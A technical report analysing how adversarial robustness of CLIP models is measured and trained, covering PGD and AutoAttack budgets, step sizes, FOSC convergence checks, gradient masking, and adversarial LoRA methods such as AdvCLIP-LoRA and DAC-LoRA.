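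Ghiasvand and colleagues varied the test budget for their ViT-B/16 models on ImageNet and found lower robust accuracy at larger ε, as the rule requires. Zhou and colleagues varied the training and test budgets together, training models at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and testing each at the budget used in its training. Their scores also fell as ε grew, but they show what the whole procedure can achieve at each budget, rather than how quickly one model's accuracy falls as the attack budget grows.

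FAP's appendix also has results for AutoAttack at the same three budgets, using two of its four component attacks. The table gives average robust accuracy, in percent, over ImageNet and ten other datasets. The baselines are versions of adversarial prompt tuning.

| Method | Trainable prompts | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvVP | Image only | 12.52 | 5.46 | 1.99 |
| AdvVLP | Image and text, independent | 16.98 | 13.95 | 9.43 |
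| AdvMaPLe | Image and text, linked | 17.40 | 14.27 | 9.56 |
| FAP | Image and text, linked | 17.41 | 14.45 | 10.23 |

The measured gaps between methods depend on the perturbation budget. When the budget rises from 1/255 to 4/255, FAP keeps 59% of its robust accuracy and AdvVP only 16%. FAP's lead over AdvVP grows from about five points to more than eight. FAP and AdvMaPLe are practically tied at 1/255, but FAP leads by 0.67 points at 4/255.

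Zhou and colleagues don't make clear whether they trained a separate model for each budget in the AutoAttack test. If they did, accuracy declines slowly partly because the models tested at larger budgets were also trained at those budgets. A single FAP model trained at 1/255 could lose accuracy faster.

The averages also don't show how much the effect of ε varies between datasets. As ε rises from 1/255 to 4/255, FAP's robust accuracy falls from 61.17% to 48.27% on Caltech101, from 30.19% to 12.27% on OxfordPets (breeds of cats and dogs), and from 8.83% to 3.21% on Food101. These are relative drops of about a fifth on Caltech101 and about three fifths on the other two. An average over a few easy datasets could make a method look much less sensitive to ε than it is.

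Changing the attack can matter as much as changing the budget. On datasets other than ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues report an average of 25.06% for FAP under PGD-100, compared with about 17.8% under AutoAttack at 1/255. This seven-point gap is about as large as the effect of quadrupling ε under AutoAttack.

### FGSM at ε = 10 and PGD at ε = 2

At equal budgets, PGD usually lowers accuracy more than FGSM does, but the ViT-B/16 results for AdvCLIP-LoRA often show the opposite. On the Flowers102 dataset, the 16-shot model with τ = 4 has 65.68% accuracy under FGSM and 83.88% under PGD-20.

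The budgets explain this. Ghiasvand and colleagues describe the tests once with ε = 10 for FGSM and ε = 2 for PGD, giving no unit, and once with 10/255 for FGSM and 1/255 or 2/255 for PGD. The missing unit is almost certainly levels on the 0 to 255 scale, since a budget of 10 would allow any image on the other two scales. FGSM therefore has at least five times PGD's budget. If the loss were linear, FGSM could raise it at least five times as much, and extra PGD steps couldn't make up the difference.

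Here are some of the 16-shot results, in percent:

| Dataset | Model | Clean | FGSM, 10/255 | PGD-20, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CLIP-LoRA | 73.41 | 14.56 | 5.51 |
| ImageNet | AdvCLIP-LoRA, τ = 1 | 72.03 | 44.41 | 30.24 |
| ImageNet | AdvCLIP-LoRA, τ = 4 | 71.69 | 47.42 | 50.08 |
| Flowers102 | CLIP-LoRA | 98.19 | 17.39 | 13.09 |
| Flowers102 | AdvCLIP-LoRA, τ = 4 | 97.70 | 65.68 | 83.88 |
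| Food101 | AdvCLIP-LoRA, τ = 4 | 84.24 | 32.68 | 48.56 |
| Food101 | AdvCLIP-LoRA, τ = 6 | 83.68 | 66.18 | 55.57 |

At 16 shots and τ = 4, accuracy is higher under PGD than under FGSM on all eight datasets. At τ = 1, it is lower under PGD on all eight, even though PGD has a fifth of FGSM's budget. The same is true of undefended CLIP-LoRA and every model trained with one shot. This is probably because the loss of a weakly defended model curves sharply within 10/255 of the image, so a single large step in the initial direction overshoots many of the worst perturbations. Successful adversarial training tends to make the loss more nearly linear, which lets FGSM benefit from its larger budget.

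Every perturbation within 2/255 is also within 10/255, so the accuracies in the PGD column are upper bounds on true robust accuracy at both budgets. For undefended CLIP-LoRA on ImageNet, robust accuracy at 10/255 is at most 5.51%, although accuracy under FGSM is 14.56%. For the Food101 model with τ = 6, the upper bound is 55.57%, so the FGSM accuracy of 66.18% overstates robustness at 10/255 by at least 10.6 points.

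That Food101 figure is doubtful for another reason. Between τ = 4 and τ = 6, accuracy under FGSM rises from 32.68% to 66.18%, while accuracy under PGD rises by only seven points. Caltech101 and DTD, a dataset of textures, show similar jumps under FGSM at the same τ. All three datasets show the jump at 1, 4 and 16 shots, while the other five change much less. A difference in the test settings for those runs would explain this pattern better than a sudden gain in robustness. Gradient masking could also explain it, and running PGD at 10/255 on the same models would help show how much of the gain is real.

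## Step count, step size and whether the attack has converged

Papers usually name a PGD attack by its number of steps, as in PGD-20 or PGD-100, but that number is hard to interpret without the step size α. In k steps, a pixel value can move at most kα, so an attack that starts from the original image can reach the edge of the ε-box only if kα ≥ ε. For example, twenty steps of ε/40 get at most halfway to the edge, while two steps of ε are more than enough to reach it.

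### How far the steps can go

An attack that starts from the original image needs a reach (step size α times number of steps k) of at least ε to move a pixel value to the edge of the box. A random start can put the value near the opposite edge, so the attack may need a reach of up to 2ε. A common rule of thumb sets α to 2.5ε/k, which gives a reach of 2.5ε for any k.

Published step counts and step sizes for CLIP vary widely. Chen and colleagues train ADAPT, their adversarial prompt-tuning method, with 3 steps of size 2ε/3 and test it with 100 steps of size ε/4 from a random start. Zhou and colleagues train FAP with 2 steps of size ε. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) test APD, their prompt-tuning method from *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models*, with 100 steps of size ε.

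| Attack | Steps and step size | Total reach | Steps from the original image to the edge | Steps from one edge to the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAP, training | 2 of ε | 2ε | 1 | 2 |
| ADAPT, training | 3 of 2ε/3 | 2ε | 2 | 3 |
| Rule of thumb, k = 20 | 20 of 2.5ε/20 | 2.5ε | 8 | 16 |
| ADAPT, testing | 100 of ε/4 | 25ε | 4 | 8 |
| APD, testing | 100 of ε | 100ε | 1 | 2 |

The 20-step attack takes almost seven times as many steps as ADAPT's training attack, but its steps add up to only a quarter more distance. Its advantage is recomputing the gradient more often on the way to the edge of the allowed perturbation. Both 100-step tests are called PGD-100, although one uses steps four times as large as the other.

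Once the steps together can move a pixel by 2ε, the full width of the box, extra reach has no value in itself because projection cancels any movement out of the box. Large steps also make the search coarse. With a zero start and α = ε, a pixel value can change only by −ε, 0 or ε, while α = ε/4 allows nine different values. At a budget of 1/255, the coarse version has the one practical advantage of changing pixels by whole levels, so the perturbation survives when the attacker saves the image to an ordinary file, which would round away a change of a quarter of a level.

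Some papers leave out the step size. Umrajkar describes the robustness test for DAC-LoRA as PGD with 20 iterations and a stated budget, which isn't enough to work out the reach (step count times step size). If the reach from a zero start is only ε/2, the attack is a test at half the stated budget, and the resulting accuracy will be too high.

### What extra steps buy and what they cost

Once a pixel value reaches the edge of its allowed range, further steps move it only if its gradient changes sign. If the loss were linear, the sign would never change and the extra steps would have no effect. In a neural network, changing some pixels alters the gradient at others, so a value can reach the wrong edge and later steps can move it to the other one. For example, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was about four points lower under a 20-step attack than under a 7-step attack.

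More steps can't always make up for a step size that is too large. In the earlier two-pixel example with a curved margin, darkening pixel 2 lowers the margin only for the first 1.5/255. If the attack starts from zero and uses steps of 1/255, that pixel ends up alternating between −1/255 and −2/255, and the lowest margin the attack finds is −0.007, however many steps it takes. Steps of 0.5/255 can reach −1.5/255, where the margin is −0.009.

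Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the image encoder. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, PGD-100 needs 5 million of each, plus a final forward pass per image to classify the result. The steps have to run in sequence because each one starts from the image the last one produced. An evaluator can save time by dropping images as soon as the model misclassifies them, so undefended models are faster to test than robust ones.

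Adversarial training runs the attack on every batch, so it uses far fewer steps. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-Language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues) adversarially fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with 3 attack steps per update. Using 2 steps instead cut the training time from 73.1 to 53.9 minutes per epoch. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over 15 datasets, fell only from 42.72% to 42.50%. The paper's standard step size equals ε, so two steps are enough to cross the box.

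### Why the result is an upper bound

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, however many steps the attack takes. PGD-100 visits at most 101 points in the ε-box, and a model that classifies all of them correctly can still misclassify a point the attack didn't visit.

An evaluator can combine attacks to get a tighter upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If a model correctly classifies 50 of 100 images under one attack and 52 under another, but only 45 under both, its worst-case accuracy on those images is at most 45%.

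Comparing two defences is harder, because the difference between two upper bounds on robust accuracy does not bound the true difference. If defence A scores 25% and defence B scores 20% under the same attack, B may still be more robust, because the attack may miss more of A's errors.

### Measuring convergence with FOSC

An evaluator can also check how much the attack still stands to gain. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019 and Umrajkar applies to CLIP, estimates this from the gradient. Let δ be the current perturbation and g the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image. FOSC is the largest increase in loss that a linear approximation predicts for a move to any other perturbation δ′ within the budget:

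c = max ⟨δ′ − δ, g⟩

The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. As in the derivation of FGSM, the largest possible value of ⟨δ′, g⟩ is ε‖g‖₁. Subtracting what the current perturbation already achieves gives

c = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩

Each pixel value adds to c the size of its gradient times its distance from the edge that the gradient points towards. These contributions are never negative, so c is zero only when every value with a nonzero gradient has reached that edge. A low c means the attack has nearly converged.

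In the simpler two-pixel example, the gradient is (3, −1) and the budget is 2/255, so ε‖g‖₁ is (2/255) × 4 = 8/255. After one step of 1/255, δ is (1, −1)/255 and ⟨δ, g⟩ is (3 + 1)/255, which leaves c = 8/255 − 4/255 = 4/255. After the second step, δ is (2, −2)/255 and ⟨δ, g⟩ is 8/255, so c = 0 and the attack can't gain any more by following the gradient.

A FOSC value of zero doesn't prove that the attack has found the highest loss in the box. For example, suppose the attack can change a single pixel by up to 2/255. Brightening the pixel raises the loss steadily, for a gain of 2/255 at the upper edge. Darkening it by 1/255 lowers the loss by 1/255, but darkening it by another 1/255 raises the loss by 4/255, for a net gain of 3/255 at the lower edge. PGD from the original image follows the gradient to the upper edge and stops there with c = 0, although the loss is higher at the lower edge.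 FOSC uses only the gradient at the current point, so it can't detect that higher loss.

More worryingly, c is also zero when the gradient is zero, whatever the perturbation. An attack on a CLIP model whose softmax has saturated can therefore appear to have converged before it has changed a pixel. Dividing c by ε‖g‖₁ makes this easier to notice, because the ratio is undefined when the gradient is zero, and an evaluator is less likely to mistake an undefined value for convergence. In the first two-pixel example, the ratio falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 and then to 0, and scaling the loss up or down doesn't change it.

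A large FOSC value c can also be misleading. In the example with the curved margin, the gradient at (2, −2)/255 is (3, 5), because the attack has darkened pixel 2 too far and now has to brighten it. This makes c 20/255, but brightening can gain at most 2.5/255. The value is so much larger because c uses a linear approximation, which treats the loss as rising all the way across the box. If c keeps jumping between high and low values, the step size is probably too large.

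Recording FOSC during an evaluation takes little extra compute, since PGD already computes the gradient at every intermediate image. Umrajkar uses FOSC during training to decide when to stop each attack.

### Checking for gradient masking

Masked gradients can produce a low c, so an evaluator needs checks that compare whole attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend several that don't require knowing how the defence works.

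More steps can't raise accuracy if the attack keeps the most damaging image it has found and the starting point and α stay the same. Under the 2.5ε/k rule, however, PGD-100 takes smaller steps than PGD-20 and follows a different path, so accuracy could rise slightly even if nothing is wrong with the attack. To test for convergence, an evaluator should fix α and increase only k.

A very large perturbation budget must drive accuracy to about zero. At ε = 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The model assigns that grey image a single class, so on a test set with equal numbers of images in K classes, its worst-case accuracy is at most 1/K, or 0.1% for ImageNet. If accuracy under PGD is much higher than that, the attack is failing.

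PGD must also beat FGSM at the same ε, since it can take the same first step and then improve on it. The published results for AdvCLIP-LoRA don't allow this check, because Ghiasvand and colleagues gave FGSM an ε at least five times as large as PGD's.

Lastly, a white-box attack must beat a transferred one. Luo and colleagues tested five prompt-tuning defences at 1/255 with PGD-100 and with 100 steps of TI-FGSM, a transfer attack that smooths the gradient so that the perturbation carries over better to other models. The table gives average robust accuracy on 11 datasets, in percent.

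| Defence | Trainable prompts | ViT-B/16, PGD-100 | ViT-B/16, transferred | ViT-L/14, PGD-100 | ViT-L/14, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT-T | Text | 3.86 | 31.60 | 38.03 | 64.55 |
| APT-V | Image | 39.72 | 60.29 | 48.49 | 64.33 |
| APT-VL | Image and text | 43.78 | 59.55 | 69.19 | 72.71 |
| FAP | Image and text | 45.25 | 59.88 | 69.95 | 72.75 |
| APD | Image and text | 48.38 | 63.76 | 73.53 | 76.79 |

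All five defences pass this check on both architectures. PGD-100 is never weaker than the transferred attack on any individual dataset, and it ties only twice, both times for FAP on the texture dataset DTD. The tie on ViT-B/16 may be a copying error, since the transferred score of 40.1% is at least 12 points below that of every other defence with image prompts.

The ViT-L/14 results still look suspicious. For the three defences that train both kinds of prompt, PGD-100 beats the transferred attack by only about three points, compared with about fifteen on ViT-B/16. An attack with full access to the model should have a larger advantage over one computed on another model.

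APT-T's 38.03% robust accuracy on ViT-L/14 is even more surprising, because the method trains only text prompts and uses OpenAI's released image encoder, which had no adversarial training. On ViT-B/16 it reaches only 3.86%. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to a more robust backbone. The same gap would appear if the white-box attack often failed on the larger model, possibly because of confident predictions in 16-bit precision. Luo and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on ViT-B/16, where APT-T scored close to zero on many datasets. Running it on ViT-L/14 would help settle the question. Until someone does, the high robust accuracies on ViT-L/14 deserve less trust than the lower ones on ViT-B/16.

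### Random restarts and AutoAttack

Random restarts help when PGD climbs the wrong slope. In the single-pixel example, a uniform random start has a one in four chance of falling on the side that leads to the lower edge. Five independent starts find that edge with probability 76%, and ten with probability 94%. Compute grows in proportion to the number of restarts, though they can run in parallel. Restarts help little against vanishing gradients, because a saturated model may have no useful gradient at any of the starting points.

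Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks that fail in different ways. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), one using the cross-entropy loss and the other the DLR loss. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, halves it when the loss stops improving, and then resumes from the best image found so far. The large early steps let it move far enough from the starting image, and the smaller later steps let it converge. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, randomly alters square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. It uses only the model's outputs, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

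Zhou and colleagues ran only AutoAttack's two APGD attacks on FAP, arguing that adversarial prompt tuning does not rely on obfuscated (masked) gradients. But they left out Square Attack, the component best suited to testing that assumption. Their AutoAttack scores are therefore looser upper bounds on robust accuracy than the full set of attacks would give.

### What stronger attacks changed for CLIP

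Even undefended CLIP looks slightly more robust under PGD than it is. Dong and colleagues report AutoAttack results for ViT-B/32, with a standard budget of 1/255. Zhou and colleagues tested the same model with PGD-100. On the ten datasets common to both tests, average accuracy is 4.4% under PGD-100 and 1.4% under AutoAttack. Much of the gap comes from Caltech101, where accuracy under AutoAttack is 11.72%, less than half the PGD-100 figure. On ImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack is zero. Differences in class descriptions or test images may explain part of the gap, but one would expect a stronger attack to lower accuracy.

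FAP's seven-point drop between the same two attacks cut its lead over AdvVP, the baseline that trains only image prompts, from about twelve points to five. AdvVP's score on the same ten datasets barely changed, going from 12.97% to 12.7%. The two sets of scores may come from different training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but PGD-100 seems to have missed many more of FAP's errors than of AdvVP's.

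Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested existing defences alongside ADAPT in 2026. They trained the prompt-tuning methods on half of each dataset's classes and attacked the models at 4/255 with PGD-100, AutoAttack and CW, the attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses the margin loss. TeCoA, the exception among the defences, adversarially fine-tunes CLIP's own weights and got no further training on these datasets. ADAPT-M is a version of ADAPT that adds image prompts. These are the average robust accuracies on the new classes, in percent:

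| Defence | What it trains | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack | Share lost from PGD to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | CLIP's weights | 14.90 | 14.59 | 13.18 | 12% |
| APT | Text prompts | 9.83 | 9.45 | 8.56 | 13% |
| ADAPT | Text prompts | 14.41 | 13.64 | 12.59 | 13% |
| FAP | Image and text prompts | 14.98 | 13.32 | 12.19 | 19% |
| ADAPT-M | Image and text prompts | 16.45 | 14.86 | 13.79 | 16% |

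FAP is just ahead of TeCoA under PGD-100 but about a point behind it under both other attacks. It also falls behind ADAPT. A paper that reported only PGD would have ranked FAP second, but it ranks fourth under AutoAttack. The two methods with image prompts lose the largest share of their accuracy, perhaps because cross-entropy gradients are less reliable for those models.

The averages contain an arithmetic error. Chen and colleagues say they averaged over ten datasets, but the PGD column matches their results for the individual datasets only if the total is divided by eleven. The PGD figures are therefore about 9% too low, and should be 16.39% for TeCoA and 16.48% for FAP. The other columns probably have the same error, in which case the shares lost are still right. The rankings within each column are correct either way.

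Luo and colleagues found that APD led FAP on ViT-B/16 by 3.13 points under PGD-100 and by 3.42 points under AutoAttack, the stronger test. APD also had the best AutoAttack score on ten of the eleven datasets. All the methods were much less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD-100. PGD-100's step size may be part of the reason, since 100 steps of size ε search the box coarsely, but AutoAttack also adds other losses and attacks.

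Dong and colleagues (CVPR 2026) evaluate with PGD-20, CW and AutoAttack together. Their models were adversarially trained on ImageNet and tested zero-shot, with no few-shot adaptation to the test datasets. The main model scored 44.34% under PGD-20 and 42.72% under AutoAttack, which is 1.6 points lower. A version that trains image prompts instead of the encoder scored 34.97% under PGD-20 and 32.29% under AutoAttack, which is 2.7 points lower. AutoAttack can't run in its usual form on one of the datasets, the medical image set PatchCamelyon, because it has only two classes and AutoAttack's DLR loss needs at least three.

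AutoAttack removed about 4% of the measured robustness of Dong and colleagues' main model, but nearly 30% of FAP's in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Because these losses vary so much, a PGD score can't be converted into an AutoAttack score with a fixed correction. A lead of one or two points under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence that one CLIP defence is more robust than another.

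## How adversarial LoRA training works with few examples

Adversarial training with LoRA uses perturbed images to update only the small matrices A and B. AdvCLIP-LoRA and DAC-LoRA both apply this to CLIP with a few labelled images per class, but they search for perturbations differently and minimise different losses.

### The min-max problem

Suppose the training set has n images xᵢ with correct classes yᵢ, and L(A, B; x, y) is the cross-entropy loss of the adapted CLIP. The usual objective of adversarial training is

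min over A, B of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(A, B; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation of each image that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation searches for LoRA matrices that keep the loss low despite those perturbations. Neither problem can be solved exactly for a network like CLIP, so training alternates between a few attack steps and one weight update.

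The weight update works as in ordinary LoRA training. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to an adapted weight matrix W₀ + BA, computed on the perturbed images. By the chain rule, the gradient for A is BᵀG and the gradient for B is GAᵀ. The first update changes only B, so a rank-2 correction then depends on its layer's input only along the two random directions in A.

A small training set makes the outer problem harder. On 16-shot EuroSAT, CLIP-LoRA trains more than a thousand parameters for each of the 160 images. Recomputing the perturbations on every pass gives the model new versions of the images, but they all lie within ε of the same originals. A model can therefore learn to resist attacks on its training images and still fail on attacked test images.

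### AdvCLIP-LoRA step by step

Ghiasvand, Oskouie and colleagues (2025) train A and B by descending the loss while a perturbation δ ascends it. In outline, their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start from the pre-trained CLIP with LoRA matrices A and B and a perturbation δ.
2. Take a batch of M training images and add δ to them.
3. Average the gradient of the loss with respect to δ over the batch, move δ in that direction, and project it back onto the ε-box.
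4. Repeat step 3 until δ has had τ updates.
5. Hold δ fixed and take one gradient step on A and B to lower the loss.
6. Keep δ and return to step 2.

In symbols, with η_δ as the learning rate for the perturbation, step 3 is

δ ← Π(δ + η_δ · (1/M) Σᵢ ∇_δ L(A, B; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ))

The number of inner updates τ is how many times the attack updates the perturbation δ before each weight update. At τ = 10, one weight update takes about eleven times as many image-encoder passes as in clean training. The text encoder adds less computation, because the class embeddings can be computed once and reused for all τ updates. If dropout stays on during the attack, the loss function changes at random between inner updates, so each update to δ follows the gradient of a different function.

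PGD uses the sign of the gradient, but the update above uses the gradient itself, so the gradient's size affects how far δ moves. Ghiasvand and colleagues set the learning rate η_δ to 0.05/‖δ‖, so it shrinks as the perturbation grows. If ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm, changing every value by one level gives a rate of about 0.033, and changing every value by ten levels gives about 0.0033. The rule is undefined at δ = 0, so training must start from a nonzero δ or handle the first update separately.

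This rate divides by the norm of δ, so the step is still proportional to the gradient. Dividing by the norm of the gradient instead would fix the step's length. When CLIP assigns very high probability to the correct classes, the gradient is tiny and δ barely changes. Adversarial training could then become close to clean training without any obvious sign in the loss.

After training, Ghiasvand and colleagues keep the weights with the best validation accuracy. Choosing by clean accuracy could favour weights from before the model had gained much robustness. Choosing by accuracy under attack avoids that, but it requires running an attack at every check and may favour weights that happen to resist that attack. Both methods need labelled validation images, which are scarce in a few-shot task.

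### One shared perturbation or one per image

Read literally, the algorithm trains against a single perturbation that it adds to every image, because it averages the gradient over the batch and carries one δ forward. The PGD test attack fits a separate perturbation to each image. The literal algorithm therefore works on a different objective:

min over A, B of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (1/n) Σᵢ L(A, B; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

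For any A and B, the inner maximum with a shared perturbation is never larger than with per-image perturbations, because an attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each image can also choose the same one for all of them. A model can do well on the shared objective and still fail when the attacker perturbs each image separately.

With CLIP-LoRA's batch size of 32, the shared attack could raise each image's loss by only about 18% as much as that image's own FGSM perturbation would. This rough estimate assumes that the loss is linear in δ and that the gradients for the M images in a batch are equally large and unrelated to one another, with normally distributed entries. Changing every pixel value by ε in the direction of the average gradient's sign then raises each image's loss by about 1/√M as much as its own FGSM perturbation would. Real gradients are partly similar across images,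 which helps the shared attack, but carrying δ across many batches removes much of what is specific to any one image.

With CLIP, some of the gradients also oppose each other. The attack on a cat image pushes its embedding from "a photo of a cat" towards "a photo of a dog", and the attack on a dog image pushes the other way. If the encoder responded to pixel changes in the same way for both images, and CLIP were equally confident about both, the two gradients would cancel exactly. The same holds for more classes. The average gradient at the embeddings is

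(1/γ) Σₖ (p̄ₖ − fₖ)tₖ

where p̄ₖ is the average probability the model gives class k over the batch and fₖ is the share of images that belong to class k. It is zero whenever the model predicts each class about as often as it occurs, even if it makes many mistakes on individual images. In practice the encoder responds differently to each image, so the pixel gradients don't cancel completely.

Training on a shared perturbation could still teach the model to ignore pixel patterns that damage many images at once. Some of those patterns probably also occur in per-image attacks, so the training could offer some protection against PGD, but probably less than training on per-image perturbations with the same budget.

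The notation may also obscure an ordinary per-image attack. Programs often store the perturbations for a batch as one array, with a separate slice for each image. The gradient of the average loss with respect to that array gives each image its own gradient, divided by M, so gradients from different images don't cancel. The training code would show which attack was used, because for a batch of 32, a per-image δ would have the shape 32 × 3 × 224 × 224 and a shared δ would have the shape 3 × 224 × 224.

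The meaning of τ depends on how the program handles δ between batches. If it resets a per-image δ for every batch, τ is the number of attack steps, and τ = 1 is a single-step attack. If one δ persists across batches, even τ = 1 gives it 500 updates over 500 batches. A third possibility is that the program carries an array of perturbations from batch to batch, so each new image starts from the perturbation of an earlier one.

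In the abstract of the revised version, Ghiasvand and colleagues describe an optimisation over "low-rank adapters and adversarial perturbations". The plural is weak evidence that training used a separate perturbation for each image. AdvCLIP-LoRA's large gains under per-image PGD would also be easier to explain if it did.

### The convergence theorem

The first version of the paper includes a proof that the algorithm converges. Let F(A, B, δ) be the average loss under a shared perturbation, and let Φ(A, B) be its maximum over all δ in the ε-box. In essence, the theorem says that the algorithm can reach LoRA matrices for which

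E‖∇Φ(A, B)‖ ≤ ν

Here E is the average over the random choice of batches, and ν is a tolerance that can be as small as one likes. The paper writes this tolerance as ε, which this report uses for the budget. Once the gradient is this small, small changes to A or B can't lower the worst-case loss much.

The proof assumes that the gradient from a random batch is correct on average and has limited variance. It also assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most a constant ℓ times the distance moved. Finally, it assumes that the loss is strongly concave in δ, meaning that it curves downwards by at least μ in every direction.

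In standard analyses of such algorithms, the number of weight updates grows as κ²/ν² and the batch size as κ/ν², where κ = ℓ/μ. Halving ν therefore takes four times as many updates on batches four times as large. The analyses also require the weights to move much more slowly than the perturbation δ, so that δ can keep up with the changing model.

The assumption about batches is reasonable for a few-shot dataset, since averaging over all 160 EuroSAT images would remove the sampling noise. Smoothness is also plausible, but its constant may be very large. With two classes and γ = 0.01, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's lead in cosine similarity reaches 2,500, compared with at most 0.25 at γ = 1. Bounding the constant also requires limiting the size of A and B, since each appears in the other's gradient.

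Even if every assumption held, a small gradient wouldn't mean the model was robust. For example, if A and B are both zero, the condition holds for any ν, but the model is the original CLIP, with no defence.

### Why the loss is not strongly concave

Strong concavity has an exact definition. For any two perturbations δ and δ′ in the box,

F(δ′) ≤ F(δ) + ⟨∇F(δ), δ′ − δ⟩ − (μ/2)‖δ′ − δ‖²

with μ greater than zero. The proof needs this for good reasons. It guarantees that there is exactly one worst perturbation, that gradient ascent can find it, and that it moves only a little when the weights change a little. Carrying δ forward from one weight update to the next is then a sensible way to track it.

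Deep networks don't generally satisfy this condition, and a successful attack is enough to show that a particular model violates it. The ε-box contains −δ whenever it contains δ, and the clean image lies halfway between the two. For a concave loss, the value at the midpoint must be at least the average of the values at the ends:

F(0) ≥ ½F(δ) + ½F(−δ) ≥ ½F(δ)

The second inequality holds because cross-entropy is never negative. So if the loss is concave, no perturbation in the box can more than double it. In the earlier two-pixel example, the attack lowered the probability of the correct class from 88% to 24%. This raised the loss elevenfold, from 0.13 to 1.43, so the loss can't be concave.

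The same argument applies to the average loss under a shared perturbation. The assumption therefore rules out most of the attacks that make adversarial training necessary. A model violates the assumption if it starts with a low clean loss but fails under attack.

Simple classifiers also violate the assumption that the loss is strongly concave in δ. Cross-entropy is convex in the class scores, so if the scores are linear in the pixels, the loss is convex in δ too. A network that is nearly linear across the ε-box, as successful adversarial training tends to make it, would behave similarly. Mądry and colleagues also found more errors by using random restarts, which would gain nothing if the loss were strongly concave, because every run that converged would end at the same perturbation.

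Subtracting a penalty (λ/2)‖δ‖² with a large enough λ would make the loss strongly concave, but it would also change the problem. The attack would then produce small perturbations rather than the most damaging ones in the box, so a proof for the penalised loss wouldn't cover a PGD attack that can use the full budget without penalty.

The implementation differs from the theory in other ways. Standard convergence proofs use fixed learning rates chosen from ℓ and κ, whereas the implementation's rate, 0.05/‖δ‖, changes throughout training. The proofs also bound the gradient at some point along the run, but Ghiasvand and colleagues choose the final weights by validation accuracy. The theorem treats δ as a single variable, so if the code fits a separate perturbation to each image, it solves a different inner problem from the one the proof covers.

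The theorem is best read as an analysis of a simplified problem. It gives a reason to expect alternating updates to behave well when the inner problem is easy, but it doesn't guarantee that they will for CLIP. The revised paper's abstract no longer mentions a convergence guarantee and instead adds tests on new classes and on datasets not used in training. The case for the method now depends mainly on experiments.

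### DAC-LoRA and its falling threshold

DAC-LoRA, which stands for Dynamic Adversarial Curriculum, perturbs each image separately and makes the attack stronger as training goes on. Umrajkar controls its strength with FOSC, the estimate of how much more the attack could raise the loss. PGD stops on an image as soon as its FOSC falls below a threshold c_t, which shrinks with the training iteration t:

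c_t = max(c_max − t · c_max/T′, 0)

The threshold starts at c_max = 0.1 and is 0.05 halfway through the curriculum, whose length is T′. Early in training, PGD can stop after a few steps, far from convergence. Later it has to get closer to convergence, where following the gradient gains nothing more. In Umrajkar's plots for the ViT-B/16 models, the average number of PGD steps rises during training.

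Once t reaches T′, the FOSC threshold is zero. FOSC is never negative, so it can't fall below the threshold, and every attack runs for the maximum number of steps. From then on, DAC-LoRA is adversarial training with a fixed-length attack.

Starting with weaker attacks makes sense for CLIP because the model has no defence at first. A full attack makes it misclassify almost every training image, often by a wide margin. At γ = 0.01, a wrong class that leads by 0.10 in cosine similarity gives a loss of about 10, so training would begin with large losses on images whose features mostly match the wrong class. A weaker attack preserves more of the correct features for the LoRA matrices to use.

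A small gradient also makes FOSC low, so an image that CLIP classifies very confidently can fall below the threshold almost immediately. The attack on that image is then weak, even if more steps would have made the model misclassify it.

The effect of the threshold also depends on whether the program averages or sums the loss over a batch. Umrajkar uses batches of 128, so if the loss is averaged, each image's gradient and FOSC are 128 times smaller than if it is summed. A threshold of 0.1 would then correspond to 12.8 on the scale of a single image's loss. On that scale, 0.1 is strict, because a rise of 0.1 in the loss lowers the probability of the correct class by only about a tenth of its value. Someone who copied the threshold without the same averaging could get a very different curriculum.

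Umrajkar gives 500 iterations for all experiments, but the pseudocode runs through every batch in the dataset at each iteration. UCF101, a dataset of human actions with 101 classes, has 404 training images at four shots, which make up to four batches. So 500 iterations could mean 500 weight updates or about 2,000. The perturbation budget for training is also unclear, because Umrajkar gives 8/255 for the core method and 2/255 for the main comparison.

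The general version of the curriculum uses more gradient steps than PGD needs. It runs the attack from the clean image at the lowest strength, checks FOSC, and starts again at a higher strength if the result is too weak. Raising the strength from 1 to 10 steps this way takes 55 gradient steps. Continuing the same PGD run and checking FOSC after each step takes 10, and produces the same images if the perturbation starts at zero and the step size is fixed.

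### DAC-LoRA's loss compared with TRADES

DAC-LoRA updates A and B to minimise the sum of two terms:

L(h(x_adv), y) + β · L_sim(h(x), h(x_adv))

The first is cross-entropy on the perturbed image x_adv. The second is a cosine similarity loss, presumably 1 minus the similarity, which pulls the embeddings of the clean and perturbed images together. Umrajkar sets β to 1 and describes the loss as inspired by TRADES, an earlier method of adversarial training whose objective is

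L(h(x), y) + β · KL(h(x) ‖ h(x_adv))

TRADES asks the model to classify the clean image correctly and to give nearly the same class probabilities after the attack. Raising β puts more weight on resisting the attack and less on clean accuracy. The two objectives look alike but treat the clean image differently:

| | TRADES | DAC-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy uses | Clean image | Perturbed image |
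| Second term compares | Class probabilities | Image embeddings |
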